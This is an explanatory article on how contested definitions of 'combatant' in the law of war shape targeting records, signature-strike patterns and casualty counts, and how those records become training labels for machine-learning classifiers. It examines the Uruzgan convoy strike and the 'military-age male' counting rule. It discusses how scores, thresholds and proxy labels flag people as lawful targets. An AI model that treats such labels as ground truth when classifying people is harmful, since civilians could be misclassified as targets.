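# How past targeting records carry disputed definitions of "combatant" into machine learning

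## Who may be attacked in war, and what a training label is

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep records of the people they watch, place on target lists, strike, and count as enemy dead. Engineers can train machine-learning systems on these records to find patterns in past cases and use them to sort new ones. A file about a man who died in one war may therefore help an analyst decide whether another man, years later, is an enemy fighter. Most of these files depend on the word "combatant" or a substitute such as "militant", "operative" or "enemy". Governments, military lawyers and the Red Cross disagree about whom the word covers, and the people who filled in the records did not all use the same rule.

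The word "combatant" has two senses. In the strict sense, a combatant is a member of the armed forces of a state that is party to a war, except medics and chaplains. These combatants have a right to fight, so their captors cannot prosecute them for lawful acts of war and must hold them as prisoners of war, but the enemy may attack them at any time. No such status exists in a war between a state and a rebel group. In everyday military and press use, a combatant is anyone the speaker believes it is lawful to attack. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) uses the wider sense. For deciding whom American forces may attack, it also classes members of insurgent groups as combatants, calling them "unprivileged" because they have no right to fight.

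### The legal categories

The central rule of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is that each side must distinguish fighters from civilians and may direct its attacks only at fighters and military objects. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or, in a war between states, to the rare group of inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader.

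Membership in a state's armed forces is easy to establish because national law defines it and uniforms and units show it. Soldiers are lawful targets whatever they are doing, even queuing for food or sleeping. If a state incorporates its police or border guards into the army, they count as soldiers too. People who leave the service and return to civilian life regain their protection from attack.

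The two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but do not define the phrase. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which the International Committee of the Red Cross published after five meetings with legal experts, is the best-known attempt to define it. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. Second, the harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. Third, the act must aim to help one party to the war at the expense of another. Planting a mine meets all three conditions, but selling bread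 to the person who plants it does not, because the sale does not directly cause the harm.

American lawyers use a longer and looser list of considerations. They count acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations, but not buying war bonds, giving moral support or working in a distant munitions factory. They also disagree with the Red Cross about how long a civilian who fights loses protection. For Melzer, a civilian who fights now and then loses protection during each act, including the preparation and the journey there and back, and regains it afterwards. The Department of Defense rejects this as a "revolving door" and holds that someone with a pattern of such acts remains a lawful target in the intervals. Both sides agree that a civilian who fights once and will not do so again regains protection.

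Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers prisoners, people who have surrendered, people disabled by wounds, sickness or shipwreck, and anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Whether a person may be attacked can therefore change within minutes, but a database entry usually records their status at a single moment.

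### Two tests for belonging to an armed group

In many wars, a state fights a group that has no uniforms, no public membership list and no basis in national law. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, separates the question of what makes a collection of people an organised armed group from the question of how an attacker is to tell who is a member. The Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree mostly about membership.

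Melzer counts only the fighting wing of a rebel movement as an armed group in the legal sense, not any political or humanitarian branches. The group's members are the people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight qualifies even before fighting. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight, as do people who only buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons away from any specific operation, though they all run a higher risk of being killed in attacks on fighters near them.

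A person's tie to a group may come from clan, family or forced recruitment, and Melzer thought such ties too prone to error and abuse to use in deciding who may be attacked. The guidance is the Red Cross's own reading of the law and binds no government, and the experts the Red Cross consulted did not all agree with it.

Under the American test, a person is a lawful target if he is "formally or functionally" part of the group. A rank, an oath, a uniform or a name on a membership list may show formal membership. Because groups hide these things, the Department also accepts less direct signs, such as acting on the group's orders, using safehouses closed to outsiders, travelling its clandestine routes, or moving with its members in remote places. Functional membership covers people so integrated into the group that an attacker may impute its hostile intent to them. One sign is work like that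 of "combat, combat support, or combat service support" troops in a state army, where service support includes supply, transport and feeding. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave a shorter version in a 2016 speech quoted by Savage (2016). He said officials look at whether someone does for the group what targetable soldiers do for a state, gives others orders to do so, or has taken steps that "reliably indicate meaningful integration into the group".

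The Department's main reason is that people who belong to a hostile group share its hostile intent. Its second reason is that the group can give any of them a combat role at any time, whatever work they normally do. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017), a US Marine Corps lawyer, argues that the same rule should apply to both sides, because an army's mechanics and supply clerks are lawful targets at all times. If the rebels' mechanics are not, the law protects the side that hides among civilians.

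*Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, an essay in the online law journal Just Security, accepts the parity argument and the broad American approach but criticizes the list of signs. Many of the signs come from court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay. A state may detain far more people than it may kill, and American judges tend to defer to the government on detention. People who live under a group's rule may also have little choice about using its guesthouses or roads.

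The essay's other objection, which seems the most important, is that parity doesn't settle whether a rebel cook is more like a soldier or a civilian contractor. State armies rely on both, and a contractor who accompanies an army keeps civilian protection. Melzer compares the cook to the contractor, while the Pentagon compares him to the enlisted soldier. The Pentagon's comparison is convincing where the group drills everyone and moves people between the kitchen and the front line. It is much weaker where the cook is a local hired for his cooking.

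### One man, three jobs

Suppose a group that controls a town pays a man a monthly wage, first as a cook, later as a driver, and finally as a police officer. Neither test depends on the wage.

The Red Cross considers the cook a civilian unless he also fights. Under the American test, cooking for fighters on the group's orders looks like service support, which would make him a lawful target even asleep at home. But the Pentagon does not apply this to everyone who feeds the enemy. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, Savage asked about a Bedouin clan that camps beside militants, sells them food and washes their clothes. The Department replied in writing that such people are non-combatants, even if they are inside the camp and know that an attack may come, because they are not part of the group. The cook's status under the American test therefore depends largely on whether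 he works for the group or only sells to it, which is hard to tell from drone footage.

A driver whose regular job is to take fighters to ambushes is a lawful target under both Melzer's test and the American one, because the drive is part of the attack. If he instead moves smuggled rifles from the border to a warehouse, for no particular operation, Melzer still counts him as a civilian. Under the American test he is probably a member of the group, since armies have transport troops too. The Pentagon would also treat some drivers as lawful targets without finding that they are members. Its manual lists delivering ammunition to the front as direct participation in hostilities, and cites a 2007 military commission's finding against Salim Hamdan, who was driving two surface-to-air missiles towards a battle.

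The police job is harder to classify, and an American lawyer could defend either answer on whether the officer may be attacked. If he only chases thieves, he has no combat function under Melzer's test, and the American manual lists ordinary policing among the things that are *not* direct participation. But the manual also lists following the group's directions as a sign of functional membership, and a police officer employed by the group does that as part of his job. The Just Security essay criticizes the manual for not warning about groups with separate political or social wings that provide public services.

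### When nobody is sure

Attackers often have to decide whether to strike a man without knowing what he does for a living. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Melzer applies the same rule when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The United States never ratified the protocol, and from 2015 the Defense Department's law of war manual rejected any legal duty to presume that someone is a civilian. The Department's lawyers argued that such a duty would demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemies would exploit it.

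On 31 July 2023 the Department reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise, although a footnote adds that this does not introduce courtroom rules of evidence. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, compared the old and new wording in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) and disliked the change. They observed that the treaty rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the new American presumption is the starting point for every decision, and they worried that soldiers would hesitate. In a separate essay, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had advised commanders on targets objected that nobody had stated how much certainty it takes to overcome the presumption.

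It is unclear how much difference the change made. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, called it a significant shift in legal interpretation that left confusion about how to apply it. Michael Meier, a senior Army law-of-war lawyer, said it matched existing practice, but the second part of the Articles of War essay disputes this. Huston (2018) gives Meier some support, describing a routine of first treating everyone as not subject to attack, and only then considering the armed forces, armed groups and direct participation in turn. But this is one person's account, and others may have worked differently.

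The presumption of civilian status probably still stands on paper. The Department of Defense now keeps its 2023 announcement in a "historical collection" on its website, but it does not appear to have published any later revision. The presumption does little good, however, if few people are left to check the evidence against it, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who protect civilians. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant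 to speed up the remaining work.

### From a person to a label

The machine learning discussed here starts with a set of *examples*, one for each person. Each example has *features*, which are measurements such as how often the person's phone changes its SIM card, which places the person visits, and whom they call. Each also has a *label*, the category that somebody assigned to the person, such as "combatant" or "civilian". During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs are close to the labels, without checking whether the labels are correct.

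The finished model takes the features of a new person and produces a *score*, for example between 0 and 1. People choose a *threshold*, perhaps 0.8, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more people and usually adds more mistakes, while raising it misses more of the people the user is looking for. A score of 0.8 means, at best, an 80% chance that whoever labelled the training examples would have called the person a combatant, not an 80% chance that the person is one. The law does not supply the right threshold, because the American presumption has no stated degree of certainty and the treaty rule refers only to "doubt".

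*Precision* is the share of flagged people who really belong to the class, so it depends on how the class is defined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system flags 500 people in the town from the last example: 200 fight for the group, 150 cook, drive or do repairs for its fighters, 100 are its clerks and police officers, and 50 have nothing to do with it. On the Red Cross test, the precision is 200 out of 500, or 40%. On the American test, it is 70% if all the support workers count as members and none of the clerks and police do. If "combatant" means anyone on the group's payroll, it is 90%. The model and the 500 people are the same in all three cases, so an officer can learn almost nothing from a precision figure without knowing the definition used.

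Nobody can check the label "combatant" by looking at the man again, as they could check the label "cat" by looking again at a photograph. Whether he is a combatant depends on what he did, how often and for whom, and on which legal test the labeller had in mind. The label is a judgement that somebody made on a certain day, from certain evidence, under a certain rule, and the history of those circumstances is its *provenance*. People who document deaths in war face the same problem. Every Casualty's *Combatant status*, guidance for these recorders, explains continuous combat function to those who take their categories from humanitarian law. A database that follows that guidance and a military database might both have a column headed "combatant" but classify cooks differently.

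A column with only two values also cannot record doubt. Under the presumption of civilian status, a clerk who knows nothing about a dead man should enter "civilian". Under a counting rule that American officials described to the *New York Times* in 2012, and that the government denies using, the same clerk would enter "combatant" if the man was of fighting age.

Often nobody makes the judgement, and the label records something easier to observe. This is called a *proxy label*. To identify a group's fighters, an agency may record who is on the group's payroll or has stayed in one of its safehouses. These records can be accurate and still be a bad guide to who fights.

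### Two ways for a label to go wrong

An analyst might mark a schoolteacher as a combatant because he shares a name with a fighter. The Red Cross and the Pentagon would both call that a mistake if they knew the facts, and better evidence, such as a second source or a check of where the fighter was that week, would correct it. The analyst might also mark the group's cook as a combatant, knowing what the man does and applying the American test with care. The label is correct under that test, but a lawyer who follows Melzer would call it wrong. More evidence about the cook would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what he does.

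The usual checks catch labels that are wrong under an agreed definition, but not labels that are correct under a disputed one. An auditor who reinvestigates a sample of files can estimate how many contain mistaken identities, but would pass the cook's label every time. Two analysts with the same instructions would also agree about him, so a high rate of agreement is little evidence that the instructions were right. Changing his label requires a decision about the definition by someone with the authority to make it.

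In real files, it is hard to tell whether a label reflects a factual mistake or a disputed definition. Suppose an old entry contains only a name, a date and the word "combatant", and a reviewer discovers that the man drove a truck. The analyst may have mistaken a civilian for a gunman, or may have correctly identified a supply driver and counted him as a member of the group. To tell which, the reviewer needs to know what the truck carried, why the analyst chose the label and which rule was in force that day.

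## How living people are classed as targets: named lists and signature strikes

Since 2001 American officials have chosen people to kill in counterterrorism strikes in two ways. In a "personality strike", they target a particular man after building a file of evidence against him. In a "signature strike", they attack people whose names they do not know, because the way those people behave fits a pattern that officials link to fighters. Most American drone attacks up to 2013 were signature strikes, according to *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller 2013), a study of their legality.

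### A name and a file

Intelligence officials in the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's most secret raids, compile the case for killing a named person. The case goes to senior officials and then to the president, who decides. *'Military Age Males' in US Drone Strikes*, by the British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), outlines this process, relying partly on reporting by The Intercept, a news site that obtained secret slides about it. The person on the list cannot see the file. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a 2018 US court ruling, a man named Kareem's only basis for inferring that he had been listed was that he had survived five near misses in three months.

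In May 2013 the White House announced that, outside areas of active hostilities, it would kill only people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". That standard is based on how dangerous someone is, while the legal tests of membership are based on the person's role in a group. A propagandist who urges attacks on Americans might seem dangerous to an official but still be a civilian under Melzer's test.

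Strikes on named people are easier to defend in law than signature strikes. Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, in *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, consider it relatively straightforward to target a known operational leader of an enemy group. They find it harder when the attacker is unsure who the target is, or when the target is only a foot soldier.

The file covers only the named man, but the missile often kills people around him too. In November 2002 a CIA drone in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner whose voice an analyst had just recognised on a satellite phone. Five other men died with him, and the CIA had not known who they were. An official said afterwards that the agency would not have fired if the women in the party had been in the same car. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* counts this as the first signature strike, which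 stretches the term because Harithi had a name and a file. The CIA accepted the deaths of his companions because they were men travelling with him. Reprieve, a legal charity, has alleged that attempts to kill 41 named men killed about 1,147 people.

### From a pattern to a strike

Until early 2008 the CIA had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking in Pakistan. From then on, Zenko writes, it could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying leaders on the run, if the risk to civilians seemed low. President Bush loosened the rule again that summer. One of his officials called the new standard "reasonable man" and said, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." When the CIA's deputy director told Barack Obama that the agency did not necessarily know whom it was killing, Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the practice continue in Pakistan, and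 in April 2012 he approved it for Yemen.

The US government has never published its procedure for signature strikes, but officials have described parts of it to reporters, usually anonymously. A drone films a place for hours or days, and analysts may add intercepted calls or reports from informants. If the analysts see behaviour that matches a known pattern, such as loading explosives into a vehicle, they treat the people involved as fighters, and the CIA or a military commander decides whether to strike. Obama made the final decision on named targets but did not have to approve each signature strike. Kristina Benson, whom AOAV quotes, calls the signature a "proxy" for a continuous combat function or direct participation in hostilities. The signature works like a proxy label in a training set, except that officials act on it before anyone trains a model.

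ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the patterns officials had mentioned to the press. Some were specific, such as strangers assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others included travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, or large groups of armed men. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials described stricter rules for Yemen, often saying that a strike there required a plot against Americans.

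The 2013 standard did not end the practice. Zenko reported in *Obama's Drone Strikes Reforms Don't Apply to 46 Percent* that the standard had never bound the CIA in Pakistan, where 44 of the 96 strikes since its announcement had taken place.

### Which patterns the law accepts

Heller argued in a lecture, reported by UCLA International Institute (2013), that a signature strike is lawful only if it meets two conditions. The pattern of behavior must be enough, in law, to make someone a target, and the evidence must be good enough to show that this person behaved that way. He identified at least fourteen patterns in press reports and official statements. The table gives his view on whether each pattern meets the first condition, with two closely related pairs merged.

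| Reported pattern | Enough in law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Yes | Planning an attack is direct participation |
| Transporting weapons | Yes | The weapons and the truck are military objectives |
| Handling explosives | Yes | The explosives, and the place that holds them, are military objectives |
| Known al-Qaeda compound or training camp | Yes | The site is a military objective while it has a military use |
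| Running a training camp, or training to join al-Qaeda | Sometimes | A trainee may be only a reservist |
| Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Sometimes | There must be evidence that they have a specific hostile purpose |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Sometimes | Guiding fighters counts; financing, feeding or lodging them does not |
| Rest areas | Sometimes | A barracks counts; a family house that occasionally lodges fighters does not |
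| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | No | Age, sex and location do not show membership |
| Consorting with known militants | No | At most this shows sympathy or collaboration |
| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | No | Carrying a gun is not fighting, and nearly all men in Yemen are armed |
| Suspicious compound in an area al-Qaeda controls | No | Suspicion and location do not show a military use |

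Heller criticized the targeting of military-age males most harshly. In a draft quoted in *Drones, My Lai, and Prosecuting the Powerful* (2012), he traced the practice to Vietnam, where Colin Powell, then an army officer, saw helicopter pilots fire in front of any suspicious-looking man and then at him if he moved.

An American government lawyer would dispute some of the rows marked "no", because Heller relies on the Red Cross view of membership. The Pentagon's list of signs of membership includes travelling with a group's members in remote places, so under that list consorting with militants could be one piece of evidence among several. It would still be weak evidence on its own, and a signature strike may be based on little other evidence.

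In several of the rows marked "yes", the lawful target is an object rather than a person. A truck full of rifles is a lawful target whoever drives it, and Heller reasons that the deaths of the people moving the weapons are permissible collateral damage. Yet under Melzer's test the driver may be a civilian if the rifles are not meant for a particular operation. A strike can therefore be lawful and still kill a civilian, and a clerk who assumes that everyone killed in a lawful strike was a fighter will misclassify such a driver.

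Heller's other question, about evidence, is harder for outsiders to answer because the government keeps both the patterns and the intelligence secret. He argued that an agency can confirm someone's membership only by tracking the person over time with intercepted calls and human sources. Agencies rarely spend that effort on low-level militants, and they have few sources in places like Pakistan's tribal areas. CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, also thought it was difficult to tell whether someone even does support work for a hostile group without several kinds of intelligence gathered over a long time.

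### The Uruzgan convoy

The best record of how observers decide that unidentified people are targets comes from an air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A commander on the ground ordered it to protect his troops, so it was not a CIA signature strike. But, as in a signature strike, he had no names and relied on what people watching a video thought the travellers were doing.

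The Pentagon released Major General Timothy McHale's investigation in 2011, and ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 2 of 28)* (2011) is one part of it. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the crew's cockpit conversations and radio messages. The geographer Derek Gregory used both the investigation and the transcripts to reconstruct the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

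While American special forces and Afghan troops waited in the village of Khod to search it at dawn, a Predator drone followed vehicles travelling in the dark some distance away. The passengers were all civilians. They included men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

Information about the people in the drone's video reached the commander through several others. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by Andrew Cockburn, describes a team of six in Florida who watched the video and typed their conclusions into a chat room. In Nevada, a member of the drone's crew read these messages to the pilot, who chose what to pass on by radio to a controller with the troops. The controller then told the commander.

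At first the crew talked about "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 5.34 a.m. the Florida analysts reported "a possible weapon on the MAM" in the back of a truck. MAM stands for military-age male, and the crew used the term from then on.

Two minutes later the analysts reported at least one child, then that the child was helping the men load a vehicle. The pilot said that this "means he's guilty". The sensor operator, who controls the camera, suggested "maybe a teenager". The pilot complained that the analysts should have written "possible child". When they reported two children, he told the controller that there were "two possible children". After 7.30 he relayed a count of 21 MAMs, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without checking with the analysts in Florida, the sensor operator guessed about 12 years old, and the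 pilot radioed "early teens". The analysts then revised their count to one adolescent, and the controller replied that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

Over two hours, a child was redescribed as a possible child, then a teenager, then a potential fighter. The controller told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as 13, so the category included boys most people would expect it to exclude. The count of "no females" was also wrong. A woman travelling in the convoy later said that men and women got out to pray when it stopped at dawn. The sensor operator took the prayer as a sign that they were Taliban.

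The crew treated missing evidence as evidence, so they had little to weigh against their suspicions. When they saw no weapons, they assumed the men had wrapped them in their clothes or left them in the vehicles. After hearing about an adolescent, one crew member said, "Pick up a weapon and you're a combatant, that's how it works." Neither the Red Cross nor the Pentagon defines a combatant that way. After the vehicles turned west, away from the troops, the analysts wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be outflanking anyone, but the pilot did not pass this on.

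The people watching were less certain than the written record suggests. At 5.36, two minutes after the analysts reported a possible weapon, the special operations headquarters in Kandahar logged "PID" (positive identification) of 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. Nobody added to the log for the next two hours, while the crew argued about the children. The helicopter crews who would carry out the attack took off expecting 35 to 50 Taliban. They later heard that there were at least three weapons and 21 military-aged males (MAMs), but no one mentioned adolescents or children, according to Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015).

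The helicopters fired, then stopped when their crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians, according to *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022), though another account gives no more than 16. Commanders took nearly 12 hours to report what McHale called "ample evidence" of civilian casualties, according to the Portland Press Herald.

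McHale put much of the blame on the drone crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he found that the crew led the commander to believe that only armed insurgents were in the vehicles. A military summary on DVIDS, the US forces' media service, also criticises the headquarters for failing to analyse the situation, and mentions formal reprimands. Holder sees a more general problem in the rules, which gave the crew reasons to look for weapons and military-age males because identifying them made the strike count as compliant with the law.

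Whether the commander needed approval also depended on how he classed the people in the convoy. He would have needed his superiors' permission if he had said he was attacking a particular Taliban leader, but he could order a strike on unnamed people who posed an imminent threat on his own authority. The controller later said the commander had believed there was a senior Taliban figure in the convoy, while the commander said he had ruled that out.

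### Do the patterns find fighters?

Defenders of signature strikes correctly point out that irregular fighters wear no uniforms and that the law has never required an attacker to know his target's name. Philip Mudd, a former deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, added a practical argument, which emptywheel's *Philip Mudd Makes the Case for Signature Strikes Against Banksters* quotes mockingly. He wrote that al-Qaeda and its affiliates are loose collections of militants rather than hierarchies that collapse when their managers die, and that signature strikes had destroyed the "complex support structure" beneath the leaders. This defence is much stronger under the American view of membership than under Melzer's.

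Officials also credit signature strikes with killing important people. Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015) reports that one killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen, in June 2015, although the CIA had not known he was there. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) repeats an official's 2011 claim that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. But if signature strikes were more than twice as common, each one killed fewer wanted people on average. The same article cites a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were organisers or leaders whose identities could have been known beforehand. The figure does not establish whether the other 92% were fighters.

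The approach also classifies groups of people as a whole. An official told ProPublica that if fighting-age men are in a house where others are making explosives, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that effort". Common Dreams' *Boy's Death in Drone Strike Tests Obama's Transparency Pledge* (2013) reports this alongside a White House statement denying any such blanket rule for men of military age. The assumption seems reasonable for a small bomb workshop but not for a large family compound.

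Officials claimed that mistakes were few, and Obama's adviser John Brennan called civilian deaths from drones "exceedingly rare". But Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, found that the government's figures for Pakistan differed significantly from nearly every other estimate. Part of the gap may come from how officials recorded the deaths of men of fighting age.

The best evidence on misidentification comes from other air campaigns. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, into an Islamic State fighting position and struck the building. In another case, a couple and their two children were driving away from the fighting in a car that American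 forces mistook for a bomb. A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 closely resembles one of the reported signatures. The military said at first that the car it had hit had visited an Islamic State safe house. Three weeks later it admitted that the strike had killed ten people, all civilians, seven of them children.

These cases show that trained observers with good cameras can mistake ordinary behaviour for a hostile pattern. This is a serious problem for signature strikes, in which the pattern may be the only evidence. The cases do not give an error rate, because the Pentagon assessed strikes after someone reported harm, and nobody has compared those strikes with a random sample.

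### What each kind of strike leaves in the files

The file on a personality strike contains the target's name, the case for killing him, and a record of who approved the strike. The case may be wrong, but a reviewer can trace the man's relatives and employers, find out what he did, and ask which legal test the evidence was supposed to meet. The reviewer can establish much less about anyone killed beside him, because the file was compiled only about the target.

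The record of a signature strike contains a time, a place, some video, a pattern of behaviour, and the number of people. A reviewer who replays the video may be able to check whether the men loaded a truck, but the video will not show whom they worked for or what they did the week before. If an engineer later uses the case as a training example, the behaviour in the video will be both the evidence about the men and the reason for their label.

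The Uruzgan passengers' occupations and reasons for travelling are known only because people investigated after the strike. Otherwise, the fullest official description of them might have been the headquarters log, which recorded 43 to 55 people in two groups, carrying weapons.

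## How the dead are counted: military-age males and "enemy killed in action"

After a strike, someone has to record how many people died and whether they were fighters. American forces often cannot visit the site, so analysts work mostly from a distance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2016 *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* lists their sources as video, informants, intercepted communications, imagery, local officials and news reports. Analysts use what they learned before the strike to establish how many people were there and whether they were "engaged in terrorist activity", and later intelligence to confirm how many died and whether the dead were combatants. The beliefs that led to the strike therefore become part of the evidence about the people it killed.

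RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, reports in *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* that military procedures for assessing civilian casualties differ from one regional command to another. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) reports that each command kept its own spreadsheets, and that in one case the officials reviewing an incident could not reach the damage assessment because it was on a classified network. One officer said that data was missing, "but I can't tell you how much".

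US forces record people they count as enemy dead as "EKIA" (enemy killed in action). They use "jackpot" for a mission's intended target once they have killed or captured him. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, which draws on leaked military slides, shows how the two entries work in the case of Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Afghanistan. In November 2012 a drone crew watched a compound where Munib was known to sleep, matched a man in a white cap to phone signals linked to Munib, and fired. The summary of the strike recorded one EKIA and listed the jackpot as "pending", so the unit had counted the dead man as an enemy before confirming who he was. Five days later NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in what sounded like a different operation, so the drone may have killed someone else.

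### The rule reported in 2012

For the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) interviewed three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers. Several officials told them that the administration in effect counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Becker and Shane describe this as the CIA's method, which Obama accepted.

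Officials who defended this way of counting called it simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, are probably up to no good. One said that al-Qaeda is insular and paranoid, and that "innocent neighbors don't hitchhike rides" in trucks carrying guns and bombs to the border.

Even for the truck, that argument shows only that the unidentified men were probably militants, and the count has no category for probable militants. Suppose each of 100 such men had an 80% chance of being a militant. About 20 of them would be civilians, but under the rule none would be counted as civilians, so the total would be wrong even if officials had judged the odds correctly.

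Other officials complained at the time. One called the method "guilt by association" and said of the CIA, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." John Brennan had claimed that a year of strikes had killed no noncombatants, but three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they did not believe numbers that low.

The CIA's files, which reporters saw the following year, fit the officials' account. *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013) reviewed records of 114 strikes over 14 months from September 2010. The files listed about 600 dead and counted only one as a civilian, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. About a quarter of the dead were "other militants", a label the CIA used when it could not tell which group they belonged to. In some entries the CIA was unsure how many people had died,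 recording "seven to 10", but was sure that all of them were combatants. *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders* (Landay, 2013) found the same single civilian in a set of reports that covered up to 482 deaths in 12 months. Zenko, who had skimmed the files, wrote in *Refining the Obama Administration’s Drone Strike Narrative* that he thought the figure plausible only under the rule Becker and Shane had described.

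Officials described a slightly softer version of the rule to Engel and Windrem, in which the CIA stopped counting a dead person as a combatant only if a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more than half, showed that he was a civilian.

The strike of 17 March 2011 shows how much can depend on that. The CIA listed 20 to 22 dead, all as "other militants". US officials said the group was heavily armed and behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. Villagers and Pakistani officials said the strike killed 38 non-combatants at a *jirga*, a community meeting, where local people were negotiating over mining rights with a small group of militants. An American human rights advocate who generally doubted Pakistani claims of mass civilian deaths supported the villagers. Both sides agree that some militants were present. They dispute the status of everyone else, which a default rule decides without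 anyone having to find out who those people were.

### The official denial

In May 2013 the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* included a footnote that appears to respond to the New York Times. It stated that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that "it is not the case" that all such men near a target are deemed combatants. The Director of National Intelligence used nearly the same footnote in 2016.

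Both footnotes define non-combatants as people whom international law forbids attacking. This excludes anyone who is "part of a belligerent party", anyone taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone the United States may target in national self-defence. The 2016 document explains membership using the American test, so some drivers and cooks could count as combatants even if the analysts had every fact right.

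The Director's figures cover 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 20 January 2009 and 31 December 2015. They put combatant deaths at 2,372 to 2,581 and non-combatant deaths at 64 to 116, so non-combatants were between 2% and 5% of the dead. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. If the government's total is about right, non-combatants would be between 7% and 37% of the dead under those estimates.

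The Director gave two reasons for the gap. The government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, so it might know that a man whose neighbours called him a farmer was a fighter. Militants also spread false reports, which reached the organisations through local media. These reasons probably explain some of the difference, but they cannot explain how the government treated men about whom it had no such intelligence.

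### How far the two accounts can be reconciled

Some of the conflict is only about wording. According to the footnotes, not *all* men near a target are deemed combatants. Becker and Shane reported a presumption that evidence could overturn. A few men would always escape such a presumption, so both statements could be true. Brian Egan, the State Department's lawyer, told Savage in 2016 that being a military-age male would not be enough "on its own", either before a strike or in the reports afterwards. But the officials of 2012 had also relied on where the man was and whom he was with.

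The practice may have changed, too. Common Dreams' *Does New 'Drone Rulebook' Show Obama 'Overstated' Reform?* (2013) suggested that the first footnote might mark a major shift. Ben Emmerson, the UN investigator on drone strikes, took the footnote as proof that the rule had been a myth. The Director wrote that review methods had "evolved over time" and that analysts sometimes reassessed old strikes.

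The accounts are harder to reconcile on how to count people whose status is unknown. According to the Director, the non-combatant range includes deaths for which there was not enough evidence to call the person a combatant. The officials told Becker and Shane, and Engel and Windrem, the reverse. The Director's rule also seems to be the reverse of the Defense Department's standard, which required proof that a person was more likely than not a civilian, according to a note in Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021).

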